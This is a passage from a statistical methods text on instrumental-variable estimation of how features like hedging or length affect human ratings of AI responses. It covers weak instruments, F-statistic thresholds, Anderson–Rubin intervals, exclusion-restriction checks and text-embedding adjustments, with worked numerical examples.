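where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The fraction is 100% at $t = 0$, 41% at $t = 1$ and only 2.4% at $t = 2.3$, the value in the weak hedging study. The direct comparison there exaggerates the penalty by 0.8 points, so the bias is at most 0.02 points, which is trivial next to a standard error of 2.1.

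With many instruments, the bias can be much larger than the standard error. Suppose the researcher writes 40 versions of the instruction and collects 100 rated responses to each. The true hedging rates vary across versions with a standard deviation $s$ of 3 percentage points around an average of 20%. Two-stage least squares then amounts to plotting each version's average rating against its hedging rate and fitting a line. But a rate measured on 100 responses has a standard error of 4 points, so most of the differences between versions are chance. A formula from Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, implies that

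$$\frac{\text{bias of two-stage least squares}}{\text{bias of the direct comparison}} \approx \frac{v/n}{v/n + s^2} = \frac{1}{E[F]}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the feature within a version (0.16), $n$ is the number of responses per version, and $E[F]$ is the expected F statistic for all the versions together. The ratio is $0.0016/0.0025 = 64\%$, so the estimate centers on $-0.6 - 0.64 \times 0.8 \approx -1.1$.

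Adding more versions of the same kind makes the result more misleading. With 400 versions, the estimate still centers on −1.1, but its standard error falls from about 0.6 to 0.2. The 95% interval would typically run from −1.5 to −0.7, which excludes the true value.

This happened when the economists who used season of birth as an instrument for schooling ran some versions with 180 instruments, made by combining quarter of birth with other variables. Angrist and Kolesár recount that in 1995 Bound and colleagues replaced the real birth quarters with randomly drawn ones and got much the same estimates and standard errors.

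### How large F should be

The best-known rule, proposed by Staiger and Stock in 1997, is that F should exceed 10. Stock and Yogo gave it a firmer basis in 2005 by calculating how large F must be to rule out a given amount of bias or error. Andrews and colleagues report that, with 3 to 30 instruments, limiting the bias to 10% of the direct comparison's bias requires a minimum F between 9 and 11.5. This fits the formula above, in which an F of 10 leaves a tenth of the bias. For a single instrument, the calculation concerns false positives instead. In *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, Keane and Neal (2021) cite a threshold of 16.4 for ensuring that a nominal 5% test rejects a true hypothesis at most 10% of the time.

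These thresholds assume independent observations with equal variance. Montiel Olea and Pflueger (2013), in *A Robust Test for Weak Instruments*, drop that assumption and propose the effective F,

$$F_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat\pi' \hat Q \hat\pi}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma \hat Q)},$$

where $\hat\pi$ contains the first-stage coefficients, $\hat\Sigma$ is their variance matrix (clustered if necessary), and $\hat Q$ is the average of $Z_i Z_i'$ after removing covariates. With one instrument, it is the square of the first stage divided by its clustered standard error. Their simplest rule is that it should exceed 23.1. This is a cautious threshold, and the critical value can be as low as about 11 when there are many instruments.

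Researchers who work with ratings can easily overstate F by ignoring clustering. If four people rate each of 1,000 responses, the data file has 4,000 rows, and an ordinary F in the weak hedging study would be 5.3. But all four rows for a response record the same hedging, so there are only 1,000 separate observations of it, and the effective F is 1.3.

Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, set a far stricter standard. They show that F must exceed 104.7 for a nominal 5% test with one instrument to have an error rate of at most 5%, however bad the confounding. A researcher who keeps the threshold of 10 must instead raise the critical value from the usual 1.96 to 3.43. Either correction made at least half of the results they tested from the *American Economic Review* insignificant, though all had passed the usual tests. They also offer a less conservative procedure,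 tF, in which the critical value falls gradually as F rises.

Angrist and Kolesár reply that the worst case is unrealistic. The error rate depends on F and on the endogeneity $\rho$, roughly

$$\rho \approx \frac{\sigma_D}{\sigma_Y}\,(\beta_{\text{direct}} - \beta),$$

where $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations of the feature and the rating, and $\beta_{\text{direct}}$ is the estimate from the direct comparison. If $|\rho|$ is below 0.565, the usual test doesn't reject too often at any F, and below 0.76 its error rate stays under 10%. In the three well-known economic studies they examined, $|\rho|$ was never above 0.47.

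For the hedging study, $\rho \approx (0.4/2) \times (-0.8) = -0.16$, which is well within the safe range. More generally, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no feature is at most 0.5, so the direct comparison would have to be off by more than 1.13 standard deviations of the ratings (2.3 points in the example) for $\rho$ to leave that range. Most studies of raters that use one instrument should therefore be safe from this problem. An exception might be a study in which the same person scores both the warmth and the quality of a response. A general liking for the response could raise both scores, and if warmth had no real effect, a correlation of 0.7 between them would put $|\rho|$ at about 0.7.

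Keane and Neal object to the usual test for a different reason. Estimates that happen to land near the confounded value also tend to have smaller standard errors, so they are more likely to look significant, and the test's false positives are skewed toward that value. Angrist and Kolesár don't dispute this, but they judge a confidence interval by how often it covers the truth overall. The skew matters if a researcher plans to act only on findings in one direction, for example by penalizing hedging if raters dislike it.

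Whatever the threshold, researchers shouldn't run the full study and then discard it if F is too low. In simulations by Andrews and colleagues based on published papers, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% had error rates of up to about 35%. When they kept only the simulated datasets with an F of at least 10, the highest error rate exceeded 70%, because a weak instrument passes the threshold mainly when chance has exaggerated its first stage. But Angrist and Kolesár find that checking only the sign of the first stage roughly halves the median bias and does almost no harm. It is safest to check an instruction's strength on pilot responses that no one will rate.

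### Anderson–Rubin intervals

A method that Anderson and Rubin published in 1949 avoids the need for a threshold. Instead of estimating a ratio, it tests every possible value of the effect and keeps those that fit the data. For one instrument, the steps are:

1. Pick a candidate effect $b$, such as −3 points.
2. Subtract $b D_i$ from each rating. With $b = -3$, this adds 3 points to every response that hedged.
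3. Compare the adjusted averages in the two conditions. If $b$ is the true effect among compliers, the expected difference is zero.
4. Divide the difference by its standard error, clustered as usual, and keep $b$ if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96.
5. Repeat for a fine grid of candidates. The values that remain form the 95% interval.

Suppose the averages in the weak hedging study are exactly as expected, 6.200 and 6.182. For $b = -3$, the adjusted averages are $6.200 + 3 \times 0.20 = 6.800$ and $6.182 + 3 \times 0.23 = 6.872$. The difference of 0.072 is 1.1 standard errors, so the interval includes −3. The interval runs from −6.4 to 9.3, while the usual formula gives −4.6 to 3.4. Since no effect can exceed 9 points on a scale from 1 to 10, this interval rules out very little. In the original study, both methods give −0.84 to −0.36.

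The interval has infinite length if F is below about 3.84. This would happen if the instruction raised hedging only to 22%, because the data could not then rule out a first stage of zero, which would allow any effect of hedging. For $b = 0$, step 2 changes nothing, so the test is the ordinary comparison of average ratings. A weak first stage therefore never invalidates a test of whether hedging matters, but it makes the test less likely to detect an effect.

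Andrews and colleagues recommend reporting Anderson–Rubin intervals for any single instrument, whatever the value of F, because they lose no efficiency when the instrument is strong. For a moderately strong instrument, with an F of 16, Angrist and Kolesár calculate that Anderson–Rubin intervals are 15% to 32% longer than the usual intervals, while tF intervals are 42% longer.

Li (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models*, compared two robust methods, tF and Anderson–Rubin, on 151 published regressions. The Anderson–Rubin interval was shorter in 97% of the cases where Li could compare lengths. Of the results that were insignificant with tF, 48% were significant with Anderson–Rubin, and no result was significant only with tF. The tF method is still useful for reinterpreting a published study, since it needs only the reported t and F statistics,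 but someone who has the ratings has little reason to prefer it.

### Why the first stage is small, and how many ratings to plan for

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it conflicts with the user's request, is buried in a long system prompt, or asks for something the model does poorly. The feature may also already be near its maximum or minimum, so that even perfect compliance changes little. Contradictions, for example, are probably already rare.

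Errors in measuring the feature weaken the instrument further. With the 90%-accurate classifier from the earlier example, the measured hedging rates would be 26.0% and 28.4%. F would fall from 5.3 to 2.9, and the Anderson–Rubin interval would become infinite.

The number of ratings needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect $\beta$ at the 5% level is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{31\,\sigma^2}{\pi^2 \beta^2},$$

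where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings and $\pi$ is the first stage. This assumes independent ratings split equally between two conditions. For a hedging penalty of 0.6 points and $\sigma = 2$, it gives the last column below.

| Hedging with instruction | First stage | F, 4,000 responses | Standard error, 4,000 ratings | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | 1,350 | 0.13 | 1,400 |
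| 40% | 0.20 | 200 | 0.32 | 8,700 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 54 | 0.63 | 35,000 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 14 | 1.3 | 140,000 |
| 23% | 0.03 | 5 | 2.1 | 390,000 |

In the third row, F exceeds all but the strictest threshold, yet the standard error is larger than the effect. The thresholds show whether a researcher can trust the interval, but not whether it will be narrow enough to be useful.

Improving the instruction is usually cheaper than hiring more raters, because the number of ratings needed falls with the square of the first stage. The researcher can push the feature up if it is near its floor in ordinary responses, or down if it is near its ceiling. It often helps to compare an instruction that raises the feature with one that lowers it. Suppose that telling the model to state its answers plainly cuts hedging to 2%. Comparing that instruction with the one that yields 23% gives a first stage of 21 points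 instead of 3, so the study needs only 1/49 as many ratings. The compliers are then different responses, mostly ones that would normally hedge.

Another option is to drop prompts on topics where the instruction has no effect. If it raises hedging by 6 points on half of the topics and not at all on the rest, using only the responsive topics doubles the first stage and cuts the required ratings by a factor of four. The estimate still applies to the same compliers, because the other topics had none. The researcher should use pilot data to choose the topics before collecting any ratings.

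### Measuring the first stage without raters

Nobody has to rate a response to establish whether it hedges, so a researcher can estimate the first stage from a large set of unrated responses and the difference in ratings from a smaller rated set. Economists call this two-sample instrumental variables and use it when no single dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome. Kasenally, Guan and Windmeijer (2026), in *Two-Sample IV*, show that the calculation needs only summary statistics from the two samples. With a single instrument, the variance of the estimate is approximately

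$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\text{rating difference})^2 + \hat\beta^2\,\mathrm{SE}(\text{first stage})^2}{(\text{first stage})^2}.$$

In the weak hedging study, 200,000 unrated responses would reduce the standard error of the first stage from 0.013 to 0.0018 and raise F from about 5 to about 270. The denominator would then be far enough from zero for the usual interval to be reliable. But the standard error of the final estimate would still be 2.1 points, because almost all of it comes from the ratings, and the extra responses would only make the estimate of the instruction's small effect on hedging more precise.

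Unrated responses are more valuable when there are many instruments. Chance variation in hedging in one sample is unrelated to chance variation in ratings in the other, so it no longer pulls the estimate toward the confounded association. Kasenally and colleagues show that the bias is toward zero instead, and that the usual thresholds for F limit it as a proportion of the true effect. With 40 versions of the instruction, the estimate would center on −0.22 instead of −0.60 if each version had 100 unrated responses, and on −0.55 if each had 2,000. *Weak-Instrument Robust Tests in Two-Sample Summary-Data Mendelian Randomization* (Wang and Kang, 2019) extends the Anderson–Rubin test to two samples for studies that use genetic variants as instruments.

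The instruction must have the same effect on the feature in both samples, so both need the same model version, settings, system prompt, and mix of user prompts. If a model update doubles that effect between the rated and the unrated sample, the estimate will be half of what it should be. Keeping the effect the same is harder in conversations, because users help to shape them. Unrated responses also don't show what raters perceive, and they can't correct for side effects of the instruction or for mistakes by the classifier.

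### Many small experiments

A company that runs hundreds of small tests on its model could treat each one as an instrument. Peysakhovich and Eckles study this case with data from Facebook, where most tests have tiny effects. Their formula for the bias in the resulting estimate depends on the size of each test but not the number of tests, so running more tests doesn't reduce the bias. They propose discarding tests whose effect on the feature is hard to distinguish from chance. To choose the cutoff, they split each test group in two, estimate the effect from one half, and check how well the features in that half predict the outcomes in the other. Because the halves received the same treatment but contain different people, a cutoff that lets in too much noise leads to poor predictions.

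They tried this in simulations based on 798 Facebook test groups, using seven measures of user behavior instead of a single feature. They set the causal effects themselves. Two-stage least squares had over 70% less squared error than a direct comparison. Discarding weak tests reduced the error further, nearly to that of an estimator given the true first stages. Screening helped here because some of the Facebook tests had very large effects, so it kept mostly strong tests. The advice not to screen on F applies when all the tests are about equally weak, because screening then keeps mostly tests that look strong by chance.

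Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, keep every experiment and subtract the noise instead. In the example with 40 versions of the instruction, the covariance between average ratings and hedging rates is −0.00278. Chance accounts for −0.00224 of this, which the researcher can estimate from the variation among responses to the same version. Making the same correction to the variance of the hedging rates gives

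$$\frac{-0.00278 + 0.00224}{0.0025 - 0.0016} = -0.60,$$

which is the true effect. The uncorrected ratio is −1.1. The correction costs precision, since the standard error rises from about 0.6 to about 1.7, but this time adding versions does bring the estimate closer to the truth.

Bibaut and colleagues tested the correction on 96 comparisons from Netflix experiments, to measure how effects on a short-term metric relate to effects on a long-term one. When they shrank each experiment to one million users, the uncorrected slope was about 50% larger than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63%.

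A jackknife estimator does the same without explicitly estimating the noise. It predicts each response's hedging from the other responses to the same version, so a response's own quirks can't affect both its rating and its prediction. In *Jackknife Instrumental Variable Inference*, Crudu, Mellace and Sándor (2026) develop three jackknife tests for data with many weak instruments. None was best in all their simulations, but the one that compares how well the estimate and the hypothesized value fit the data was reliable across a range of designs. They also warn against removing the influence of covariates beforehand, a common shortcut that prevents the jackknife from eliminating the noise.

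All of these methods require the instruments together to have a real effect on the feature, but they differ in how well they work when experiments have side effects, meaning effects on ratings that don't go through the feature. The noise-subtracting estimator remains valid as long as the side effects are unrelated to how much each experiment changes the feature. Bibaut and colleagues also study limited information maximum likelihood, an older method that is more precise when there are no side effects but can be badly biased when there are.

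Side effects are the main obstacle to using the choice of model as an instrument. Arena chooses models at random, and this choice would strongly affect length. But noise subtraction would help only if the models that write more were no better or worse in other ways, and no value of F can establish that.

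## When the random change alters more than the intended feature

When a researcher tells a model to be concise, its responses get shorter but also lose content. Telling it to acknowledge uncertainty adds hedges, which make responses longer. If raters penalize the lost content or the added length, the instruction affects ratings through something other than the intended feature, and the exclusion restriction fails. The flu reminders had this problem too, but a reminder is at least separate from a vaccine. The features of a response all consist of the same words, so exclusion is the hardest of the four assumptions to defend for text.

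### The size of the error

The effect of an instruction on a single rating splits into two parts:

$$Y_i(1,D_i(1)) - Y_i(0,D_i(0)) = \underbrace{Y_i(1,D_i(1)) - Y_i(0,D_i(1))}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{Y_i(0,D_i(1)) - Y_i(0,D_i(0))}_{\text{effect through the feature}}.$$

The direct effect is the change in the rating that the instruction causes while the feature stays the same. The second part is zero except for compliers. Averaging over all responses and dividing by the first stage $\pi$ gives

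$$\text{estimate} = \text{effect among compliers} + \frac{\gamma}{\pi},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average direct effect. The bias is therefore the direct effect divided by the first stage.

Suppose the instruction in the hedging study also lengthens responses by 20 words on average, and the extra length lowers ratings by 0.10 points. Hedging then accounts for only −0.20 of the total difference of −0.30. The true effect among compliers is −0.40, so the estimate of −0.60 has a bias of −0.20. With a first stage of 0.05, the same direct effect would produce a bias of −2.0.

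More data don't reduce the bias. With 400,000 responses, a first stage of 0.05 has an F statistic of about 1,400, which satisfies every threshold, but the bias is still −2.0. A more forceful instruction reduces the bias only if its side effects grow more slowly than its effect on the feature. If the effect on hedging and the direct effect both double, the bias stays the same.

Some side effects come with the feature, as when adding a hedge to a response also adds words. This is an error if the researcher wants the effect of hedging apart from the added words, but not if the researcher wants the effect of both together. An instruction to hedge can also change responses that end up hedging no more than before, perhaps by making them stiffer, and that change is not an effect of hedging under any definition.

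### The same problem in survey experiments

Political scientists ran into this problem years ago with surveys about hypothetical situations. In a typical example, respondents read about a country that is developing nuclear weapons. A random half learn that it is a democracy, the other half that it is not, and all say whether they would support an attack. The researcher wants to estimate how believing that the country is a democracy affects support for an attack. But respondents who read the word "democracy" may also imagine that the country is a rich European ally.

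Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a survey information equivalent if every respondent would hold the same beliefs about such background features under either version, so that $B_i(Z{=}1) = B_i(Z{=}0)$ for every respondent $i$. They show that the exclusion restriction implies this condition, so researchers can test the condition even though they cannot test the restriction directly. In their survey of 3,080 Americans, the condition failed for all ten background features they asked about, including religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. Respondents' beliefs shifted in the direction one would predict from real differences between democracies and other countries.

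Raters can draw the same kind of inference. A rater who reads "I'm not certain" may decide the answer is probably wrong and mark it down for that.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways to keep the change from altering respondents' other beliefs. Asking respondents to think about the situation in general terms did little. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but not about religion or oil. The best method was a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed a democracy. An assassin shoots the president of a fragile democracy, who survives in one version but dies in the other, allowing the army to take over. This greatly reduced most of the differences. Using chance worked less well in a survey about subsidized childcare, where a lottery decided who got a place. Respondents who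 lost may have inferred that the company offered very few places.

The equivalent for raters would be to tell them that a coin flip decided which responses include caveats. They would then have little reason to infer anything from a caveat. But caveats ordinarily carry information, so the study would measure reactions to an unusual kind of caveat, and the announcement would reveal what the study was about. Telling raters whether each answer is correct is more practical, although it holds only one of their beliefs constant.

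The failed checks didn't overturn the main conclusion. In all three versions of the survey about war, respondents were less willing to attack a democracy.

Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, describe a problem in the texts themselves. Even if readers infer nothing, texts with the feature may differ from texts without it in ways the researcher didn't measure. Attributing the whole difference in responses to the feature requires assuming no aliasing, meaning that any unmeasured feature that varies with the measured one has no effect. Applying the result to other texts also requires assuming no interaction, meaning that the feature has the same effect whatever else the text contains.

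They reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% had a potential aliasing problem and 97% used only one text per condition. Their solution was to write many texts. In their Hong Kong experiment, whose data Lin and colleagues later used, they combined passages at random. This left the themes nearly unrelated to one another, so a regression could separate the themes' effects. A language model can easily produce many texts, but their features may still be related.

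### Templates as an instrument for quality

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) proposes using randomly assigned response templates as an instrument for response quality. Each template would constrain the format "independently of content". The usual instrumental-variable ratio, with quality as the feature, is then supposed to separate the effect of quality from that of surface features such as bullet points and a confident tone.

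The first difficulty is relevance. If a template changes only format, it doesn't affect the quality of the content, so the denominator of the instrumental-variables estimate is zero. Some templates probably do affect quality. For example, one that requires a section on possible objections might lead the model to include objections it would otherwise omit. But then the template is no longer independent of content, and its effect on quality (the first stage) is likely to be small.

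The second difficulty is exclusion. A template always changes the format, and the proposal exists because people worry that format influences ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found a strong association between list formatting and human choices, even in pairs of rewritten responses. If a template raises quality by 0.1 points on a 10-point scale and its layout alone adds 0.2 points to ratings, the estimated effect of one point of quality will be too high by 2 rating points. The estimate divides the layout's 0.2 points by the 0.1-point change in quality, so it amplifies the influence of format that it should remove.

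Random templates are a much better instrument for format. For quality, a researcher needs something that changes the content but not the format. One option is to give the model a reliable reference document for a random half of the prompts and then put every response into the same template. The document could still make the answers more detailed as well as more accurate. The researcher would also need experts to measure quality, because if the raters' own scores were used, the estimate's numerator and denominator would be identical and it would always equal 1.

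### Measuring other features and beliefs

The simplest check is to compare the two conditions on the other features that the pilot measured. This requires no ratings and is often very sensitive. If response length has a standard deviation of 150 words, the difference in average length between two groups of 2,000 responses has a standard error of about 5 words, so an increase of 20 words would be easy to detect. Those 20 words lower ratings by 0.10 points, which is much harder to detect because the difference in average ratings has a standard error of 0.063.

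The check can't reveal a change in something that nobody measured, and it doesn't show whether a change matters to raters.

Raters' beliefs need a separate check. Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking about beliefs that the random change might shift, that could affect the outcome, and that concern something the feature cannot actually influence. For example, they asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, which its current government could not have caused. For hedging, a good question is how difficult the rater thinks the prompt was. Both conditions use the same prompts, so any difference in perceived difficulty comes from the responses. The question should come after the rating so that it doesn't influence it.

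### A harmless rewrite as the baseline

Rewriting a text can affect how people or models respond to it even when the meaning stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone would have been misleading evidence of gender bias.

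One group of researchers recommends comparing every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. The share matters because a paraphrase alone can change a model's answers, and a more extensive one can change more of them. When asked whether patients could manage their condition at home, a small Llama model changed its answer for 6% of patients when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and for 14% when it altered 60%. The researchers used matched paraphrases as the baseline to retest an earlier finding that gender and writing style influence models' medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for expressive language and the smaller of two models. Of 14 effects that exceeded the model's ordinary random variation, 12 disappeared against the paraphrase baseline, so comparing the edits with random variation alone would not have been enough.

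The test is strict, but it can still detect effects. When the smaller model was asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed its answer 87% of the time. In a different dataset, the researchers confirmed a small bias toward classifying men as professors and women as nurses.

All of this concerns models' answers, and the lesson for human raters is narrower. Noise inflates a count of changed answers, because the count includes changes in both directions, but it cancels out in a difference between average ratings. Researchers who study raters therefore need the baseline only for side effects that push ratings in one direction, such as the polish that a rewriter adds to everything. RATE's double rewriting also removes this kind of side effect.

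When the random change is an added instruction, the baseline can be a harmless instruction of similar length, such as one to write in complete sentences. If responses with that instruction average 6.15 instead of 6.20 and hedge no more than usual, the hedging estimate becomes $(5.90 - 6.15)/0.50 = -0.50$. The comparison removes the effects that the two instructions share, which include the effect of the 20 extra words only if the harmless instruction adds them too. Yang and colleagues also point out that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly. A result no larger than the baseline therefore doesn't show that the feature has no effect.

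### Prompts on which the feature cannot move

On some prompts, an instruction has no effect on the feature. For example, regardless of the instruction, a model may never hedge when asked for the capital of France and always hedge when asked for a stock forecast. If the instruction changes ratings on such prompts, it must do so through something other than the feature, and the difference in ratings estimates this direct effect.

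If this estimate is −0.10, the researcher can subtract it before dividing: $(-0.30 + 0.10)/0.50 = -0.40$. The researcher has to choose the prompts from repeated runs in a pilot, because selecting responses from the main study by whether they hedged would undo the randomization.

Imprecision is a serious limitation. With 1,000 ratings on these prompts, the standard error of the direct effect is 0.126. Even if the estimate were −0.02, its 95% interval would run from −0.27 to 0.23, so the instruction could still have a direct effect large enough to bias the main estimate by about half a point in either direction. Reliably detecting a direct effect of −0.10 takes about 12,400 ratings, three times as many as in the whole hedging study.

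The correction also assumes that the direct effect is the same on other prompts, but extra formality may annoy raters more in an answer about the capital of France than in one about a medical symptom. The check cannot detect side effects that occur only when hedges are added, because the answers it uses gain no hedges.

### Several instructions for one feature

The overidentification test is a formal way to compare the estimates from different wordings of an instruction. They should agree apart from sampling error if every wording satisfies the exclusion restriction and hedging has the same effect on every response. Let $r_j$ be the difference in ratings for wording $j$, $\pi_j$ its first stage and $s_j$ the standard error of $r_j$. If each wording has its own comparison group and the first stages are precise, the test statistic is

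$$J = \min_b \sum_j \frac{(r_j - b\,\pi_j)^2}{s_j^2}.$$

The test assumes that a single effect $b$ fits all the wordings, and $J$ measures how badly the best value of $b$ fits them. With two wordings, the test rejects this assumption at the 5% level if $J$ exceeds 3.84.

In the running example, the true effect of hedging is −0.40 and the direct effect is −0.10. The first wording has a first stage of 0.50 and gives an estimate of −0.60. A milder wording with the same direct effect but a first stage of 0.20 would change ratings by −0.18 on average, giving an estimate of −0.90. The two estimates differ by 0.30 points, but with 4,000 ratings for each wording, $J$ is only 0.8. A reliable test would need about ten times as many ratings.

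Plotting the rating differences against the first stages is more informative than the test alone. The line through the two points has a slope of −0.40, which is the effect of hedging, and an intercept of −0.10, which is the direct effect. This interpretation assumes that the direct effect is the same for both wordings, which can't be checked with only two points.

The test cannot detect side effects that grow in proportion to the feature. If every hedge adds the same number of words, the estimates from all the wordings have the same bias, so they agree. The test can also reject when there are no side effects, because different wordings have different compliers, meaning the answers whose hedging they change. One wording may add hedges mainly to medical answers and another to answers about history, and raters may value hedging more in one subject than in the other.

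### Several features at once

If the researcher knows what the side effect is, a second instruction can help separate it from the feature. For example, to separate hedging from length, the second instruction could tell the model to say the same thing in more words.

| Instruction | Change in hedging | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge uncertainty | +0.50 | +20 words | −0.30 |
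| Say the same in more words | +0.05 | +100 words | −0.52 |

With $\beta_1$ for the effect of hedging and $\beta_2$ for the effect of a hundred extra words, the table gives two equations:

$$0.50\,\beta_1 + 0.20\,\beta_2 = -0.30, \qquad 0.05\,\beta_1 + 1.00\,\beta_2 = -0.52.$$

The solution is $\beta_1 = -0.40$ and $\beta_2 = -0.50$, so the method recovers the true effect of hedging. If the second instruction has its own 4,000 ratings, the standard error for hedging rises only from 0.126 to about 0.132. Two-stage least squares does the same calculation with any number of features, as long as there are at least as many instructions as features.

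The instructions must change the features in different proportions. If the second instruction also added 40 words for every unit of hedging, the two equations would contain the same information and have no unique solution. The method also relies on effects being similar across responses, because with several features the estimates may not be averages among compliers. Here it treats 20 words of caveats and 100 words of padding as the same kind of length, but raters may not. It also corrects only for the features in the table.

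### Allowing for a small direct effect

Since no check can establish that the direct effect, $\gamma$, is zero, a researcher can ask how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) turned this idea into a standard method. The researcher chooses a plausible range for $\gamma$. For each value in the range, they subtract that value from the ratings of all instructed responses and compute the usual confidence interval. The final interval covers all of these intervals.

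| Direct effect allowed | Range of estimates | Combined 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.85 to −0.35 |
| −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.80 to −0.40 | −1.05 to −0.15 |
| −0.20 to 0.20 | −1.00 to −0.20 | −1.25 to 0.05 |

In the hedging study, the combined interval excludes zero as long as the direct effect is no lower than about −0.18 points. Skeptical readers can use this threshold to judge the finding without accepting the exclusion restriction. With a first stage of 0.05, allowing the direct effect to range from −0.10 to 0.10 would spread the estimates over 4 points, even with unlimited data.

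The combined interval treats values of $\gamma$ at the ends of the range the same as those in the middle. A second version of the method replaces the range with a probability distribution for $\gamma$. If the researcher thinks direct effects are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error grows to $\sqrt{0.126^2 + (0.05/0.50)^2} \approx 0.16$, and the interval becomes −0.92 to −0.28.

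Both versions depend on the chosen range. A researcher who wants a clear result may be tempted to choose a narrow one, so researchers should set the range before seeing the ratings. The other checks can supply evidence for it. For example, if the only visible side effect is 20 extra words, and raters deduct at most half a point per hundred extra words, then the added length directly lowers the rating by at most 0.10 points.

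### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Adjusting statistically for the rest of the text does not use the instrument, so it replaces the exclusion restriction with the assumption that a numerical summary of the text captures everything else raters react to. The main difficulty, which Neubrander and colleagues quantified, is that a detailed summary also reveals the feature.

Imai and Nakamura address this in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* by using the internal activations of the model that wrote the text. Their method has five steps:

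1. An open-weight model writes each text, or repeats an existing one word for word, with random sampling turned off.
2. The researcher records the activations at the last token, which are 4,096 numbers for the smallest Llama 3 model.
3. A neural network compresses these numbers into a shorter summary and uses it to predict the rating, with separate predictions $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ for texts with and without the feature.
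4. A second model uses the summary to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the text has the feature.
5. The estimate is the average over texts of

$$\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0 + \frac{D_i\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_1)}{\hat p} - \frac{(1-D_i)(Y_i - \hat\mu_0)}{1-\hat p}.$$

The last two terms correct the predictions using the actual ratings. The researcher fits the models on one part of the data and computes the estimate on another. Adjusting for all 4,096 numbers would fail, because together they determine whether the feature is present. The network is instead trained to produce a summary that predicts ratings when the presence of the feature is already known, so the summary does not need to contain information about the feature.

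This method works only under an assumption the researchers call separability. The feature must be changeable without altering the other features that affect ratings, and those other features must not determine whether it is present. In one of their examples, the feature is a male pronoun and the other feature is whether the person is a doctor or lawyer. "He is a doctor" can become "She is a doctor" without changing the profession. In a second example, the feature is the title "Mr." and the other feature is a male pronoun. Changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", so the assumption fails. Hedging and topic are probably separable. Length and completeness are doubtful, because cutting a full answer to twenty words makes it incomplete.

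The researchers tested the method on 4,000 biographies of politicians written by Llama 3, with simulated ratings. In the separable case, the intended feature was military experience and the other features were topic and sentiment. In the other case, the intended feature and one of the other features were overlapping topics. The true effect was between 10 and 20 points, and the table shows the bias.

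| Confounding | Separable: difference in averages | Separable: adjusted | Not separable: difference in averages | Not separable: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.6 | −0.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Moderate | 8.0 | −1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Strong | 86.0 | −14.6 | 44.0 | 76.3 |

With separability, the adjustment removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect in 88% to 95% of simulations. Under strong confounding, though, the remaining bias was about as large as the effect. Without separability, the adjusted estimate was worse than a plain difference in averages, and its intervals never contained the true effect.

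In the failed cases, the estimated probabilities $\hat p$ were close to zero for many texts without the feature. The researchers recommend plotting these probabilities to look for this warning sign. They also suggest testing the estimate directly by having a person or a model change only the feature, collecting ratings of the edited texts and seeing whether the estimate stays the same. This costs more, but it is the only one of their checks that changes the feature.

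The method has also done well with human ratings of political texts. On 5,291 ratings of real candidates' biographies, it estimated that military experience adds 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods gave −4.3 and an implausible 45.7. The Hong Kong experiment offers a better benchmark, because Fong and Grimmer randomized the themes and an ordinary regression should be about right. For information about American commitments to Hong Kong, the regression gave effects of 5.2 and 2.7 points in the two waves, and the new method gave 6.2 and 2.0. The older methods were far off in the first wave, at 24 to 27 points. But random themes leave little confounding to remove, so this mainly shows that the method does no harm when there is little to fix. (An extension, which uses the feature in the text as an instrument for what readers perceive, needs separability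 too.)

For ratings of AI responses, the text would have to include the prompt, because a question's difficulty affects both hedging and ratings. Developers of closed models could apply the method to existing responses by having an open-weight model repeat them.

### Removing the feature from the summary

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) address the same difficulty differently in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They produce texts with more or less of a feature by steering a model's activations, and they summarize each text with an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model that represents its meaning. Because the embedding reveals the feature almost perfectly, they remove that information before adjusting for the embedding. This step, called residualization, predicts each number $x_j$ in the embedding from the presence of the feature and keeps only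 the remainder, $\tilde x_j = x_j - \hat x_j$. A simpler version drops the embedding's first principal component, the direction in which the texts vary most.

They prove that the bias is at most $2L\delta$, though their proof supports the tighter bound $L\delta$. Here $\delta$ measures how much the other features still differ between the two groups of texts after the adjustment, and $L$ is the most that ratings can change per unit of difference. Neither $\delta$ nor $L$ can be observed directly.

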